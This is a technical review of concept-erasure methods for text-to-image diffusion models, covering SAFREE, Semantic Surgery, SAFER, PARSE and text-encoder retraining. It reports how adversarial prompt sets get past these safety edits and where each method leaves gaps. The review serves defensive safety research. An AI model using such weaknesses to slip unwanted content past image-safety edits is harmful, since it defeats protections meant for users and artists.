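# Erasing concepts from diffusion models by editing text embeddings and attention, and why overlapping concepts resist it

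## How a prompt shapes an image, and what erasing a concept means

Concept erasure means changing a text-to-image model so that it no longer draws a chosen subject, style or kind of content. Most such models are diffusion models, neural networks that start from random noise and turn it step by step into an image that fits a written prompt. Developers train them on images and captions scraped from the web, so the models learn to draw nudity, violence and the styles of living artists. Developers could retrain a model on a cleaned dataset, but Bui (2025) argues in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models* that this is expensive and that requests for removal keep coming. Filters that check finished images are cheap, but anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can switch them off. Researchers have therefore tried to edit the trained model or alter its computation as it runs.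 Many of these methods change either the vectors that represent the prompt or the layers through which those vectors influence the image.

*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses the word "concept" loosely, for objects such as the Eiffel Tower, styles such as Van Gogh's, abstract notions such as freedom and sensitive categories such as violence. The concept to be erased is called the target concept. Concepts that are close to it in meaning or appearance, and should survive the erasure, are called its neighbouring concepts. For example, if the target is "weapon", a kitchen knife is a neighbour.

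### From words to vectors

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text encoder, itself a neural network, then turns the tokens into a list of vectors, one per token, called the text embedding. In the early Stable Diffusion models, on which most erasure research relies, the encoder is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It takes up to 77 tokens and turns each into a vector of 768 numbers.

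In CLIP's text encoder, each word's vector also depends on the words before it, so the vector for "bat" in "a cricket bat" contains some information about "cricket". The vector for the end-of-text token, a marker that follows the last word, can contain information about the whole prompt. Some systems use a single vector of this kind, called the pooled embedding, to represent the prompt as a whole. Blanking the vector of an unwanted word therefore leaves traces of that word in the vectors that follow it.

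When a prompt is short, the system fills the leftover positions with padding tokens. *Padding Tone* (2025), the main study of whether these tokens affect the image, tested six models by replacing either the prompt's words or its padding with "clean" padding that the encoder had processed without any prompt. Stable Diffusion 2 produced almost the same images without the original padding. The result differed for two models whose developers had trained the text encoder for image generation. In one of them, images made from the padding alone were statistically closer to the original images than those made from the words alone.

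*i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how image models have moved from CLIP to T5, a language model with separate encoding and decoding halves, and most recently to large language models and vision-language models as their text encoders. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) gave Stable Diffusion a second text encoder. *SeFi-Image* (2026) joins the internal states of several layers of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, while *Lens* (2026) takes its text features from GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters. Each encoder has its own vector space, so a direction that stands for "violence" in CLIP doesn't have that meaning in another encoder, and an edit that depends on it has to be worked out again.

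*Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) replaced the usual text embeddings with vectors that held only each word's meaning and position. Transformer-based image models still followed the prompts and kept their visual quality. This suggests that the image network does most of the linguistic decoding, and that a larger text encoder does not necessarily do more of it. If so, an unwanted meaning that arises only from a combination of harmless words may be absent from the text embedding, and editing the embedding would do little to remove it.

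### From vectors to a picture

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent. During training, the system adds noise to latents, and a U-Net, a second network that processes the grid at several resolutions, learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the system starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step, the U-Net predicts the noise from the current latent and the text embedding, and the sampler removes some of it. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

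The text enters the U-Net through cross-attention, the layers in which each image location reads information from the prompt's tokens:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The queries Q come from the image features, with one row for each location. Two weight matrices, W_K and W_V, turn the text embedding into the keys K and values V, which have one row for each token. Multiplying Q by the transpose of K gives a score for every pair of location and token. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax then turns each location's scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights form the attention map, and multiplying them by V gives each location a weighted average of the value vectors.

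Suppose the attention weights at a location where a dog is taking shape are 0.7 for "dog", 0.2 for "brown" and 0.1 for the other tokens combined. The location then receives the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A token's key thus helps determine where in the image the token has an effect, and its value determines what it contributes there. Stable Diffusion repeats this operation in layers at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes, and every layer has its own W_K and W_V. In the early versions, text enters the image network only through these matrices, which makes them attractive to edit.

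Many newer systems instead use joint attention, which puts text and image vectors into one sequence where each can attend to all the others. Some use the same weights for both kinds of vector (single-stream), and some use separate weights (dual-stream). When Zeng and colleagues trained comparable models of each type, the dual-stream version scored 86.82 on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow long prompts, compared with 84.66 for cross-attention. Some models also add the pooled text embedding to the signal that indicates how far denoising has progressed, so the text can still affect the image by this route if only the per-token vectors are edited.

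Joint attention matters for erasure because the text vectors no longer stay fixed. Under cross-attention the image network reads the same text embedding in every layer and at every step. Under joint attention the text vectors change from layer to layer, and *Padding Tone* reports that Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use padding tokens as a kind of scratch space, even though the padding holds nothing useful when it leaves the encoder. (Xie and colleagues call FLUX "attention-free". It has no separate cross-attention layers, but it does use attention.)

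In Qwen-Image, a dual-stream model, a word's meaning can move to tokens other than its own. The model's encoder wraps every prompt in a fixed chat template, which puts five template tokens after the user's words. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that on short prompts, averaging about eight tokens, these five received 76% of the attention that image locations gave to text. Yet they carry almost no information about the prompt when they leave the encoder. When Li and colleagues replaced them with an average taken over 100 other prompts, the images hardly changed (median similarity 0.99).

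In the first layer, the image locations attend to the user's words. In the second, the template tokens pick up the object's identity from the image, and deeper layers then get it from the template tokens. On prompts of about 82 tokens, the template's share of the attention fell to 29%, though each template token still received about seven times as much as each word. In a model like this, suppressing attention to an unwanted word in the deeper layers would probably achieve little, because most of the attention heads that attend to the user's words have almost no effect on the picture.

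### Guidance and negative prompts

A diffusion model that simply follows its prompt tends to follow it weakly. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition (here, the prompt) with an empty one at random, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

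ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · [ε(c) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(c) is the noise prediction for the prompt, ε(∅) is the prediction for an empty prompt, and s is the guidance scale. With s = 1, the formula gives ε(c). A larger s strengthens the prompt's effect on the image.

Negative prompts are the simplest way to suppress content with this formula, and they require no training. The user describes what should not appear, and the system uses that description in place of the empty prompt. Each step then moves the image away from the unwanted content and towards the content the user wants.

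However, the effect of a negative prompt depends on when it is applied. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked the attention maps of Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps. With "glasses" as the negative prompt, attention settled on the correct part of the face only at about the eighth step, compared with the first four steps when the word was in an ordinary prompt. The model makes the two predictions separately from the same noisy latent, so attention for the negative prompt can't settle there until a face has started to form. After that, the negative prompt removes the object by cancelling the matching part of the ordinary prediction. A negative prompt applied only during the first few steps could even add the object it named to pictures that would not otherwise have contained it. The study measured timing on only ten pairs of prompts and one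 model, so the exact step numbers may not hold for other prompts or models.

A second weakness of negative prompting follows from its formula. Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* that the guided prediction lies at a distance of s·δ from the prediction for the negative prompt, where δ is the distance between the predictions for the two prompts. As δ approaches zero, the guided prediction approaches the prediction for the unwanted content, so negative prompting is weakest when a request is closest to what it should block.

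### The two demands of erasure

The first requirement of concept erasure is that the target does not appear, however the prompt describes it. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) formally require that the edited model, given a prompt that includes the target, return no image typical of it. Synonyms, descriptions and misspellings can all lead to the same picture as the target's name. An edit's coverage is how much of the unwanted content it reaches.

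The second requirement is selectivity, the degree to which an edit leaves permitted content unchanged. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A model that produces a grey square for every prompt has perfect coverage, and an unedited model has perfect selectivity. Meeting both is hard at the border between the target concept and its neighbours, because that border separates meanings rather than words. The region it encloses need not be convex, so a point midway between two requests for weapons may represent something harmless.

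Concept erasure only has to stop a model from generating certain content, so it may leave the influence of the training examples fully intact. Machine unlearning in the strict sense tries to undo the influence of particular examples, for instance after a privacy request.

### Where an edit can act

The route from prompt to picture in a cross-attention model looks like this:

prompt → tokens → text encoder → text embedding → keys and values → attention map × values → noise prediction → guidance → cleaner latent (repeat) → decoder → image

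An erasure method can intervene at several points between the prompt and the image. It often redirects the target concept to another concept, called the anchor, such as from "nudity" to "a person" or from "Van Gogh" to "art".

| Place | What the edit changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | The vectors for this prompt, for example by projecting out the target's directions, as the method SAFREE does | During generation |
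| Text encoder | The encoder's weights, so that the target's words come out as something else | Once, stored in the model |
| Attention maps | How strongly image locations read the target's token | Either |
| Key and value weights | W_K and W_V, so that the target's words give the anchor's keys and values, as in the method UCE | Once, stored in the model |
| Values during generation | The value vectors after W_V has produced them | During generation |

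Other methods adjust the guidance formula or retrain the rest of the U-Net. Bui argues for editing the U-Net because anyone who has the model's files can undo an edit to the text encoder by restoring the original. This is a strong argument for open models, since the encoder is usually an off-the-shelf network that anyone can download. It is much weaker when a company runs the model on its own servers, where users cannot change any component.

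Xie and colleagues suggest that edits near the text generally take little compute and transfer easily, while edits deeper in the image network are more robust but take more compute. Their ratings support this only loosely. They rate the utility of closed-form edits at the text encoder "moderate" in one table and "high" in the next.

### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually measure coverage by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for unwanted content that still produce it, so lower is better. The prompts may come from a collection such as I2P, which has 4,703 prompts from real users, or from adversarial sets that researchers designed to get past safeguards. A classifier or detector usually decides whether an image contains the unwanted content, and its threshold can affect the ASR as much as the erasure method. In Bui's results for one erased model, a detector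 found exposed body parts in 13.84% of images at a threshold of 0.3 and in 1.68% at 0.8.

Papers in this literature use "erasure success rate" in two opposite ways. Kim and Qi define it as the share of images in which a classifier still finds the target, as do Xie and colleagues, so a low value is good. Bui uses it for the share in which the target is gone, so a high value is good.

Selectivity has two common measures. The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, based on the outputs of CLIP's two networks, and higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of a reference set, and lower is better. Researchers usually compute both using captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

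Good results on COCO are weak evidence that an edit spared the target's close neighbours. If 300 of 30,000 captions mention a neighbour and the edit ruins all 300 images, lowering their CLIP score from 26 to 16, the average CLIP score falls by only 0.1. FID does not measure whether images match their prompts, so a model that draws a convincing van whenever someone asks for a bus scores almost as well.

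A more direct test is accuracy on retained concepts, which measures how often a classifier recognises the concepts that should have survived in images generated from prompts for them. Bui ran this test on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes such as church, cassette player and garbage truck, erasing five and keeping five. The classifier recognised the retained classes in 78.0% of the original model's images, but in only 44.2% after erasure with CA, a method that retrains the model to draw an anchor in place of the target. FID rose only from 16.1 to 16.6 and the CLIP score fell only from 26.4 to 25.8, so judged by those scores alone, the erasure would seem to have done little damage.

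Two other methods did worse on retained classes. ESD, which retrains the model's noise predictions, scored 41.2%, and UCE scored 23.4%. UCE did enough damage to lower its average CLIP score too, to 21.4. When Bui gave UCE the list of classes to protect, its accuracy on retained classes rose to 62.1%, though the results varied very widely. Bui was comparing new methods with these older ones, so the exact ranking deserves some caution, but the gap between the averages and the retained classes is too wide to dismiss.

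Most Imagenette classes are not closely related. To test how an edit affects concepts closer to the target, Bui compared CLIP scores for individual concepts before and after erasure. Erasing "garbage truck" damaged "bus", and erasing "nudity" damaged "women" and "men" more than "bamboo" or "notebooks". Scores for neutral prompts such as "a photo" barely changed. Kim and Qi say that current benchmarks overlook effects on related concepts. They give the example that erasing Van Gogh may alter other Impressionists, and call for tests on individual concepts. Xie and colleagues use the term "locality" for how well an edit preserves closely related concepts, and measure it by the change in accuracy or prompt match on those concepts.

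## Projecting or subtracting a concept in the prompt embedding

The text embedding is the earliest place to remove a concept, because the image network has not yet processed it. An edit there needs no training, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and can vary by prompt. The two simplest edits, telling the model not to draw something and deleting the word for it, both fail.

### Why deleting the word is not enough

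In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten concepts by putting an instruction to forget the concept in front of a request for a picture of it. They then measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the prompt and its embedding of the concept, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The instruction lowered the similarity by 0.045 on average, and a control prompt that just repeated the concept scored about the same. Deleting the concept's own tokens lowered it by 0.241, while deleting words such as "forget" raised it slightly. In the finished images the effect was close to zero.

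Prompts for an image free of Van Gogh's influence also produced his style, so the failure is not limited to the odd test of a prompt that contains both a ban on a concept and a request for it. The text-encoder measurements come from CLIP, so a model that uses a large language model as its encoder may handle negation better.

Another reason deleting the word fails is that the end-of-text vectors also carry its meaning. Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "a man without glasses". An object detector scored the presence of glasses at 0.819, compared with 0.122 for "a face without glasses". The men still wore glasses when only the vector for "glasses" or only the end-of-text vectors were set to zero. The glasses disappeared when both were set to zero, but other parts of the picture often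 changed as well.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the unused positions with copies of the end-of-text token, so a short prompt has around 70 of them. Li and colleagues found that the vectors for these tokens are nearly identical and that each contains much of the prompt's meaning. When they replaced the word vectors with copies of one end-of-text vector, the images kept similar content. Together with the results in *Padding Tone*, this suggests that the image network doesn't need the padding when the word vectors are present, but can use it when they are missing.

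A concept also affects the vectors of other words in the prompt. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) added "naked" to a prompt that contained "smile" and found that the vector for "smile" changed noticeably. After they removed the vector for "naked", the model still produced sexual content from what remained in the other tokens. An effective edit therefore has to remove the concept from the vectors of other words too.

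### Removing what the tokens share

Li and colleagues stack the vector of the unwanted word and all the end-of-text vectors into one matrix. They then apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value σ, a measure of how much of the matrix lies along it. They shrink each singular value according to

σ̂ = e^(−σ) · σ

and rebuild the matrix. A singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.09, and one of 5 becomes 0.03, so the strongest directions almost vanish and the weak ones survive. In one test, setting the top two singular values to zero removed glasses or a beard from the image, while setting the bottom 70 to zero did not.

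The end-of-text vectors describe the whole prompt, so their strongest shared directions stand for "man" as well as "glasses", and the formula cannot separate the two. On 100 captions from COCO, this step lowered the detector's score for unwanted objects only from 0.451 to 0.367. The score fell to 0.132 only after a second stage, which adjusts the embedding during generation to change attention to the unwanted word while preserving attention to the other words. That stage adds about half a minute per image. An ordinary negative prompt scored 0.141 on the same test, though Li and colleagues observed that it often changed the picture's structure and style.

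The method also needs a specific word to suppress, and many prompts that lead to unwanted images contain no such word. CE-SDWV therefore builds its description of the concept in advance. A language model writes a vocabulary for the concept and sentences that use it. The text encoder processes the sentences, and CE-SDWV collects the vectors of the relevant words and the end-of-text tokens, 4,769 vectors in total for sexual content. SVD then gives the main directions of these vectors. When a prompt arrives, CE-SDWV removes those directions from every token, so it doesn't have to identify which tokens carry the concept.

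Tu and colleagues tested how many directions to remove by counting the exposed body parts that the detector NudeNet found in images generated from I2P prompts. The unedited model gave 743 detections. Removing one direction reduced this to 314, three to 243, five to 84 and nine to 62. The CLIP score on COCO fell from 30.88 with one direction removed to 30.43 with nine, and most of the drop came after the fifth. One direction is therefore far too few for a concept as broad as nudity, and each further direction also removes some permitted content.

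Enlarging the vocabulary from 50 vectors to 4,000 only slightly reduced the detections that remained after erasure, from 93 to 87, but it lowered FID from 15.89 to 13.82. The additional examples seem to have helped mainly by keeping unrelated content out of the erased directions.

Removing the directions also left the embedding somewhat unlike those the image network was trained on, and fine detail suffered. CE-SDWV repairs this during the last 20 of 50 denoising steps by adjusting the edited embedding to bring the noise prediction closer to the original, while blocking any movement along the erased directions. This lowered FID from 16.89 to 13.66 and raised the detections only from 78 to 84. Without the block, detections rose to 134.

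On UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of artistic styles and objects, CE-SDWV removed the target object in 90.9% of cases, and a classifier recognised the other objects 99.0% of the time. Tu and colleagues built the concept's directions from the same sentence template that the benchmark uses for its test prompts, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method works with other wordings.

### SAFREE: finding the tokens, then projecting them

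Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, edit only the tokens that seem to pull a prompt towards the target. The user first lists keywords or phrases for the concept. The encoder turns each into a vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix C. All the combinations of the columns form the target's subspace, and the matrix

P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

projects any vector onto it. If I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, then (I − P_C)x is the part of x that lies outside the subspace.

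The method then masks the prompt's tokens one at a time. For token i, it averages the vectors of all the other tokens and measures the length of the part of that average outside the subspace:

dᵢ = ‖(I − P_C) p̄₍without i₎‖

If the distance dᵢ is large when token i is masked, that token was pulling the prompt towards the target. SAFREE flags token i when dᵢ is greater than (1 + α) times the mean of the other tokens' distances, with α = 0.01. The margin has to be small because masking one token in a prompt of 20 moves the prompt's average embedding only slightly.

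Each flagged vector p is replaced by

P_I (I − P_C) p

The inner factor removes the component along the target's subspace. P_I then projects the result onto the subspace spanned by the masked averages, which keeps the new vector close to the range of the original prompt. The vectors of unflagged tokens do not change.

SAFREE uses the edited embedding for only some of the denoising steps. The cut-off is

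t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

rounded to a whole number, where p is the original embedding, p_proj is the projected one and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The more the projection changes the prompt, the longer the edit lasts. The range is narrow, though. A cosine of 1 gives a cut-off of 5 and a cosine of 0 gives 7, so a prompt that the projection barely alters still gets about five edited steps if any of its tokens are flagged.

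SAFREE's last component acts on the image features. It computes them once with the original embedding and once with the edited one, applies a Fourier transform to both, and compares the low frequencies, which hold the overall layout and colour. It then weakens some of the low-frequency components in the edited version. Yoon and colleagues are inconsistent about which ones. In their text, SAFREE weakens the components that are smaller than in the original, but in their formula it weakens those that are larger.

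### An example in three dimensions

Suppose each embedding has three numbers, for weapon, physical-object and countryside content. The prompt has two tokens, "gun" = (3, 1, 0) and "barn" = (0, 1, 2), and C has a single column, (1, 0, 0).

- **Masking "gun"** leaves (0, 1, 2). All of it lies outside the weapon direction, so the distance is √5 ≈ 2.24.
- **Masking "barn"** leaves (3, 1, 0). The part outside is (0, 1, 0), so the distance is 1.
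- **Flagging:** 2.24 is more than 1.01 × 1, so SAFREE flags "gun". Since 1 is less than 1.01 × 2.24, it doesn't flag "barn".
- **First projection:** (I − P_C) turns "gun" into (0, 1, 0).
- **Second projection:** P_I moves this to the nearest point on the plane through the two original vectors, which is (0.24, 0.27, 0.37).
- **Steps:** if each embedding is treated as one long vector, the cosine between the original and projected prompts is 0.68, so t′ is 5.8 and the cut-off is 6.

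The weapon content of "gun" has dropped from 3 to 0.24. It is not zero because the second projection moved (0, 1, 0) to the nearest point on the plane, which has some weapon content. Two projections in a row satisfy both conditions only in special cases. The object content has also dropped, from 1 to 0.27, and the token has gained some countryside content.

Another weakness of the flagging rule is that it compares tokens with each other rather than with a fixed standard. If every token contains the concept to a similar degree, masking any one of them makes little difference and SAFREE flags nothing. This can happen in practice because encoders spread a concept across tokens, and Yoon and colleagues report that prompts that evoke the unwanted content implicitly can still get through.

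### How well SAFREE works

The table gives the attack success rate for nudity on I2P and four adversarial prompt sets, for three versions of Stable Diffusion, before and after Yoon and colleagues added SAFREE.

| Prompt set | SD 1.4 | SDXL | SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% → 3.4% | not given | not given |
| P4D | 98.7% → 38.4% | 70.9% → 28.5% | 71.5% → 27.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% → 11.4% | 53.2% → 24.1% | 64.6% → 43.0% |
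| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% → 58.5% | 50.1% → 16.9% | 52.8% → 16.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% → 28.2% | 34.5% → 24.6% | 59.8% → 30.2% |

The CLIP score on COCO barely changed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, falling from 31.3 to 31.1. The reductions in attack success are large for a method that changes no weights, and they carry over to a model with joint attention. But on most of the adversarial sets, more than a quarter of the prompts still succeed against Stable Diffusion 1.4. Tests of CALM, a later method, also cover SAFREE-style projection on newer models.

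Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the right tokens. When Yoon and colleagues replaced the flagged tokens with blank ones instead of projecting them, the success rate was 43.0% on P4D and 51.2% on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 41.7% and 59.7% for projection alone. Projection did better on image quality, with an FID of 36.5 against 37.6 (here measured against the unedited model's images) and a CLIP score of 31.1 against 30.9.

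In tests on artists, SAFREE removed more of the target style than methods that edit or retrain weights, but it also disturbed other artists' styles more. After SAFREE removed Van Gogh, GPT-4o picked him as the artist in 35% of the images that asked for his style, down from 95%. The other methods left that figure between 65% and 95%. For four other famous artists, correct identification fell from 95% to 85% with SAFREE, and the images differed from the unedited model's far more than they did under UCE.

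The method was weaker on broader categories. On the video model CogVideoX, it cut the share of unsafe results from 76% to 30% for sexual content, but only from 80% to 59% for violence and from 73% to 64% for racism. A short list of keywords probably covers nudity much better than the many scenes that count as violent or racist.

### Semantic Surgery: subtracting a direction from the whole embedding

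Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Surgery* that editing only selected tokens leaves traces of the concept in the others. Their method subtracts the concept from the whole embedding, but only when the prompt appears to contain it. The idea of subtracting a concept comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

Let φ(p) be the full text embedding of a prompt p, with the vectors for all its positions. The concept's direction is the difference between its embedding and that of an empty prompt:

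Δ = φ(concept) − φ("")

Subtracting the empty prompt's embedding cancels whatever the two have in common, leaving what the concept adds. The edited embedding is

e′ = e − ρ̂Δ

where ρ̂ is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how strongly the concept is present. Because Δ covers every position, the subtraction also reaches the end-of-text and padding vectors.

To estimate ρ̂, the method takes the cosine between the prompt's embedding and the concept's direction and passes it through a sigmoid:

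ρ̂ = sigmoid((cos(e, Δ) − β) / γ)

β is the threshold, which Xiong and colleagues set separately for each task, and γ = 0.02 makes the transition steep. For objects, β is −0.12. A cosine of −0.06 then gives a score of 0.95, −0.12 gives 0.5 and −0.16 gives 0.12. If the score is below 0.5, the method leaves the embedding alone. This explains why a permitted prompt can come through entirely unchanged, which a fixed projection on every token cannot offer.

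Concepts erased together can overlap. "Gull" and "sparrow" both contain the idea of a bird, so subtracting their two directions would remove it twice. To avoid this, the method joins the names of the detected concepts with commas, encodes the result as one prompt and subtracts that single direction, using the highest individual score as the strength. In an example with "dog and cat playing together", this replaced the animals with playing children, while adding up the separate directions produced a muddled picture.

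### The separability assumption

The score is only useful if the cosine distinguishes prompts that contain the concept from those that don't. Xiong and colleagues state this as an assumption. For some margin ε, prompts with the concept almost always have a cosine of at least β + ε, and prompts without it almost always have one of at most β − ε. They then prove that, outside the zone between those two values, the score is within δ of the correct answer (1 or 0) if

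γ = ε / ln((1 − δ)/δ)

With the paper's γ of 0.02 and an error δ of 5%, ε is about 0.06, so the two groups of prompts must be separated by a gap of about 0.12.

Their evidence is histograms for the concepts "chair", "nude", "Van Gogh" and "red". For each concept, they generated 100 prompts containing it, 100 that replaced it with a synonym or close variant, and 100 that replaced it with an unrelated concept of the same kind. The first two groups mostly overlapped, and both were clearly separate from the third.

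This is good evidence that the score separates synonyms from unrelated things, but it doesn't test closely related concepts. The unrelated prompts replaced "chair" with something like "lamp" and "red" with something like "blue". A harder test would compare "chair" with "stool", or "weapon" with "kitchen knife", where a permitted concept may lie as close to the erased concept's direction as one of its synonyms does. If it does, no threshold on a single cosine can separate them.

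The proof that permitted content is preserved has the same gap. It shows that nothing changes when the score correctly stays below the threshold, but once the subtraction is active, it bounds the damage only by the length of the subtracted vector. Xiong and colleagues argue that the real damage is smaller because the directions of distinct concepts are nearly perpendicular, but this is doubtful for neighbouring concepts.

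Lowering the activation threshold removes the target from more images but makes images of other classes less accurate. On the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, the usual threshold of 0.5 left the target in 6.4% of images from paraphrased prompts, and a detector found the correct object for 87.4% of prompts about other classes. Those figures were 24.2% and 88.4% at a threshold of 0.95, and 3.5% and 84.9% at 0.05.

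### What the subtraction achieves

All the results for Semantic Surgery come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiong and colleagues report them both with and without an optional second pass, in which a detector checks the finished image and, if it finds the target, triggers a stronger subtraction and a new image. The second pass deals with content that the image network adds by itself. With "tree" as the target, the prompt "a road" still produced trees, because the model associates roads with trees and the embedding had nothing to subtract. (Safe Text embedding Guidance is another method that uses images to correct the embedding.)

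On the CIFAR-10 classes, the second pass lowered failures on paraphrased prompts from 6.4% to 2.0%. MACE and Receler, two strong methods that modify the model, failed on 13.8% and 10.0%. The second pass also lowered accuracy on other classes from 87.4% to 85.6%, compared with 87.3% for the unedited model. Part of this loss came from confusion between automobiles and trucks. When the target was "automobile", accuracy on the other classes was only 79.8%. Xiong and colleagues found that the detector sometimes misclassified trucks as automobiles and triggered a second subtraction on prompts for trucks.

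With the second pass, the method produced one nudity detection on all of I2P, compared with 751 for the unedited model and 82 for SAFREE. Without the second pass, it produced 47. The 47 is a better guide to what the subtraction can do, because NudeNet both triggered the second pass and counted the failures, so a picture it missed would neither trigger the second pass nor count as a failure. The object tests used a different detector for the final count.

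The method also did well with long lists of targets. With 100 celebrities erased, a face classifier recognised them in about 0.5% of images and recognised 100 other celebrities in 93.6%. With 100 artists erased, FID and CLIP score on COCO were identical to the unedited model's, presumably because everyday captions seldom scored above the method's threshold. Of 380 adversarial prompts for objects, 1.05% succeeded against the method without its second pass, compared with 3.95% against MACE and 55.80% against SAFREE.

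The subtraction itself takes about a tenth of a second per image. Xiong and colleagues caution that it depends on the text encoder representing concepts roughly as directions, and that abstract or metaphorical ideas may not have a clean direction.

### Learning the subspace from images, and widening it

SAFREE and Semantic Surgery both start from words that someone has chosen, but a model that no longer responds to "Van Gogh" may still produce images in his style when the prompt is "Starry Night". *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with SAFER, a method that learns the concept from a reference picture.

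They model the embedding of each prompt that mentions the concept as

eᵢ = aᵢv + oᵢ + nᵢ

where v is a direction that all the prompts share, aᵢ is its strength in prompt i, oᵢ comes from the object in the prompt and nᵢ is everything else. If the objects vary at random, v should stand out as the strongest direction. Chen and colleagues go further and treat the object term as averaging out to zero, which is too strong. Independence between prompts removes the correlations between their objects, but each object still adds its own variation. Their measurements support the weaker claim: for Monet's style and for "airplane", the first direction from an SVD explained far more of the variation than the second.

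If the prompts about Monet all describe paintings, the direction they have in common may partly represent painting in general, and removing it would affect other artists too.

SAFER finds v through textual inversion, which adjusts the embedding of a made-up word until the model can reproduce a given picture. This suits concepts that are hard to put into words. SAFER then puts the made-up word into many prompt templates, encodes them and takes the first SVD direction as the concept's subspace, adding further directions to cover more of the concept. Finally, it builds the projection into the cross-attention weights. The edit therefore applies to every prompt, whereas Semantic Surgery checks each prompt at generation time and leaves most of them unchanged.

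*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, July 2026) introduces PARSE, which tries to widen the subspace without harming neighbouring concepts. It projects the cross-attention values instead of the prompt embedding. To decide what to erase, PARSE measures how each token in the encoder's vocabulary changes the noise prediction compared with an empty prompt. Tokens whose effect resembles the target's become candidates, and a filter keeps only those whose images show the target. If the target is "apple", the filter removes "fruit" because many pictures of fruit contain no apples. PARSE treats the remaining vocabulary as a set to protect.

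Before projecting, PARSE removes from the erase directions any component in the span of the protected directions. For example, let "weapon" be (0.6, 0.8) and the protected concept "tool" be (0, 1), both of length 1. An ordinary projection that removes the "weapon" direction shortens "tool" to 0.6. PARSE first subtracts the "tool" component from "weapon", which leaves only the direction (1, 0) to erase. "Tool" is then unchanged, but "weapon" becomes (0, 0.8) and keeps 80% of its length.

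The protected set cannot include every remaining token, because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would span the whole value space and leave no direction to erase. The result therefore depends heavily on how many protected directions the method keeps.

PARSE then adds directions in rounds. Each round uses textual inversion to look for a new embedding that brings the target back in the edited model. PARSE takes the part of that embedding's value vector that lies outside both the erased and the protected directions, and adds it to the erased set if it is long enough. The number of erased directions therefore varies with the concept, whereas CE-SDWV uses a fixed five or ten. If the new embedding works mainly through directions that the target shares with protected concepts, the remaining part is short and PARSE adds nothing. The embedding can then still bring the target back, because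 PARSE leaves the shared directions in place to avoid damaging neighbouring concepts.

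## Retraining the text encoder

SAFREE and Semantic Surgery have to edit the embedding for every prompt. Retraining the text encoder instead permanently changes the vectors it produces for the target's words. The image network keeps its original weights, and generating an image takes no longer than before.

### The simplest objective

Bui gives the simplest version. Let τ be the text encoder, φ its original weights and φ′ its new ones. Training looks for the φ′ that minimises

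‖τ_φ′(target) − τ_φ′(anchor)‖² + λ‖φ′ − φ‖²

The first term pulls the embeddings of "nudity" and "a person" together. The second penalises changes to the weights, with strength λ.

The trouble is that the penalty measures how far the weights move, not how far the embeddings of other prompts move. Suppose the encoder were a single matrix W, and let d be the difference between the target's and the anchor's input vectors. The objective then has an exact solution, which changes the output for any input x by

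−[(d·x) / (λ + ‖d‖²)] · Wd

Each input's output moves in proportion to the input's overlap with d, so an input at right angles to d keeps its old output. With ‖d‖ = 1 and λ = 0.25, the gap between target and anchor shrinks by 80%, but the output for a neighbour x with d·x = 0.5 also moves by 40% of the original gap. The anchor's output can move too, since the anchor passes through the same matrix. In a real encoder, every prompt passes through many shared layers, so even the embeddings of unrelated prompts may change.

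*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the damage can be severe. It trained either the U-Net or the text encoder with the loss from ESD, which also has no term for other prompts. It then tested each model with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack that optimises its prompts against the model under test. The attack's success rate for nudity was 100% on unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 73.24% after training the U-Net, and 3.52% after training the text encoder. However, FID rose from 16.70 to 18.18 with the U-Net and to 59.10 with the text encoder.

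### Training on the hardest prompts

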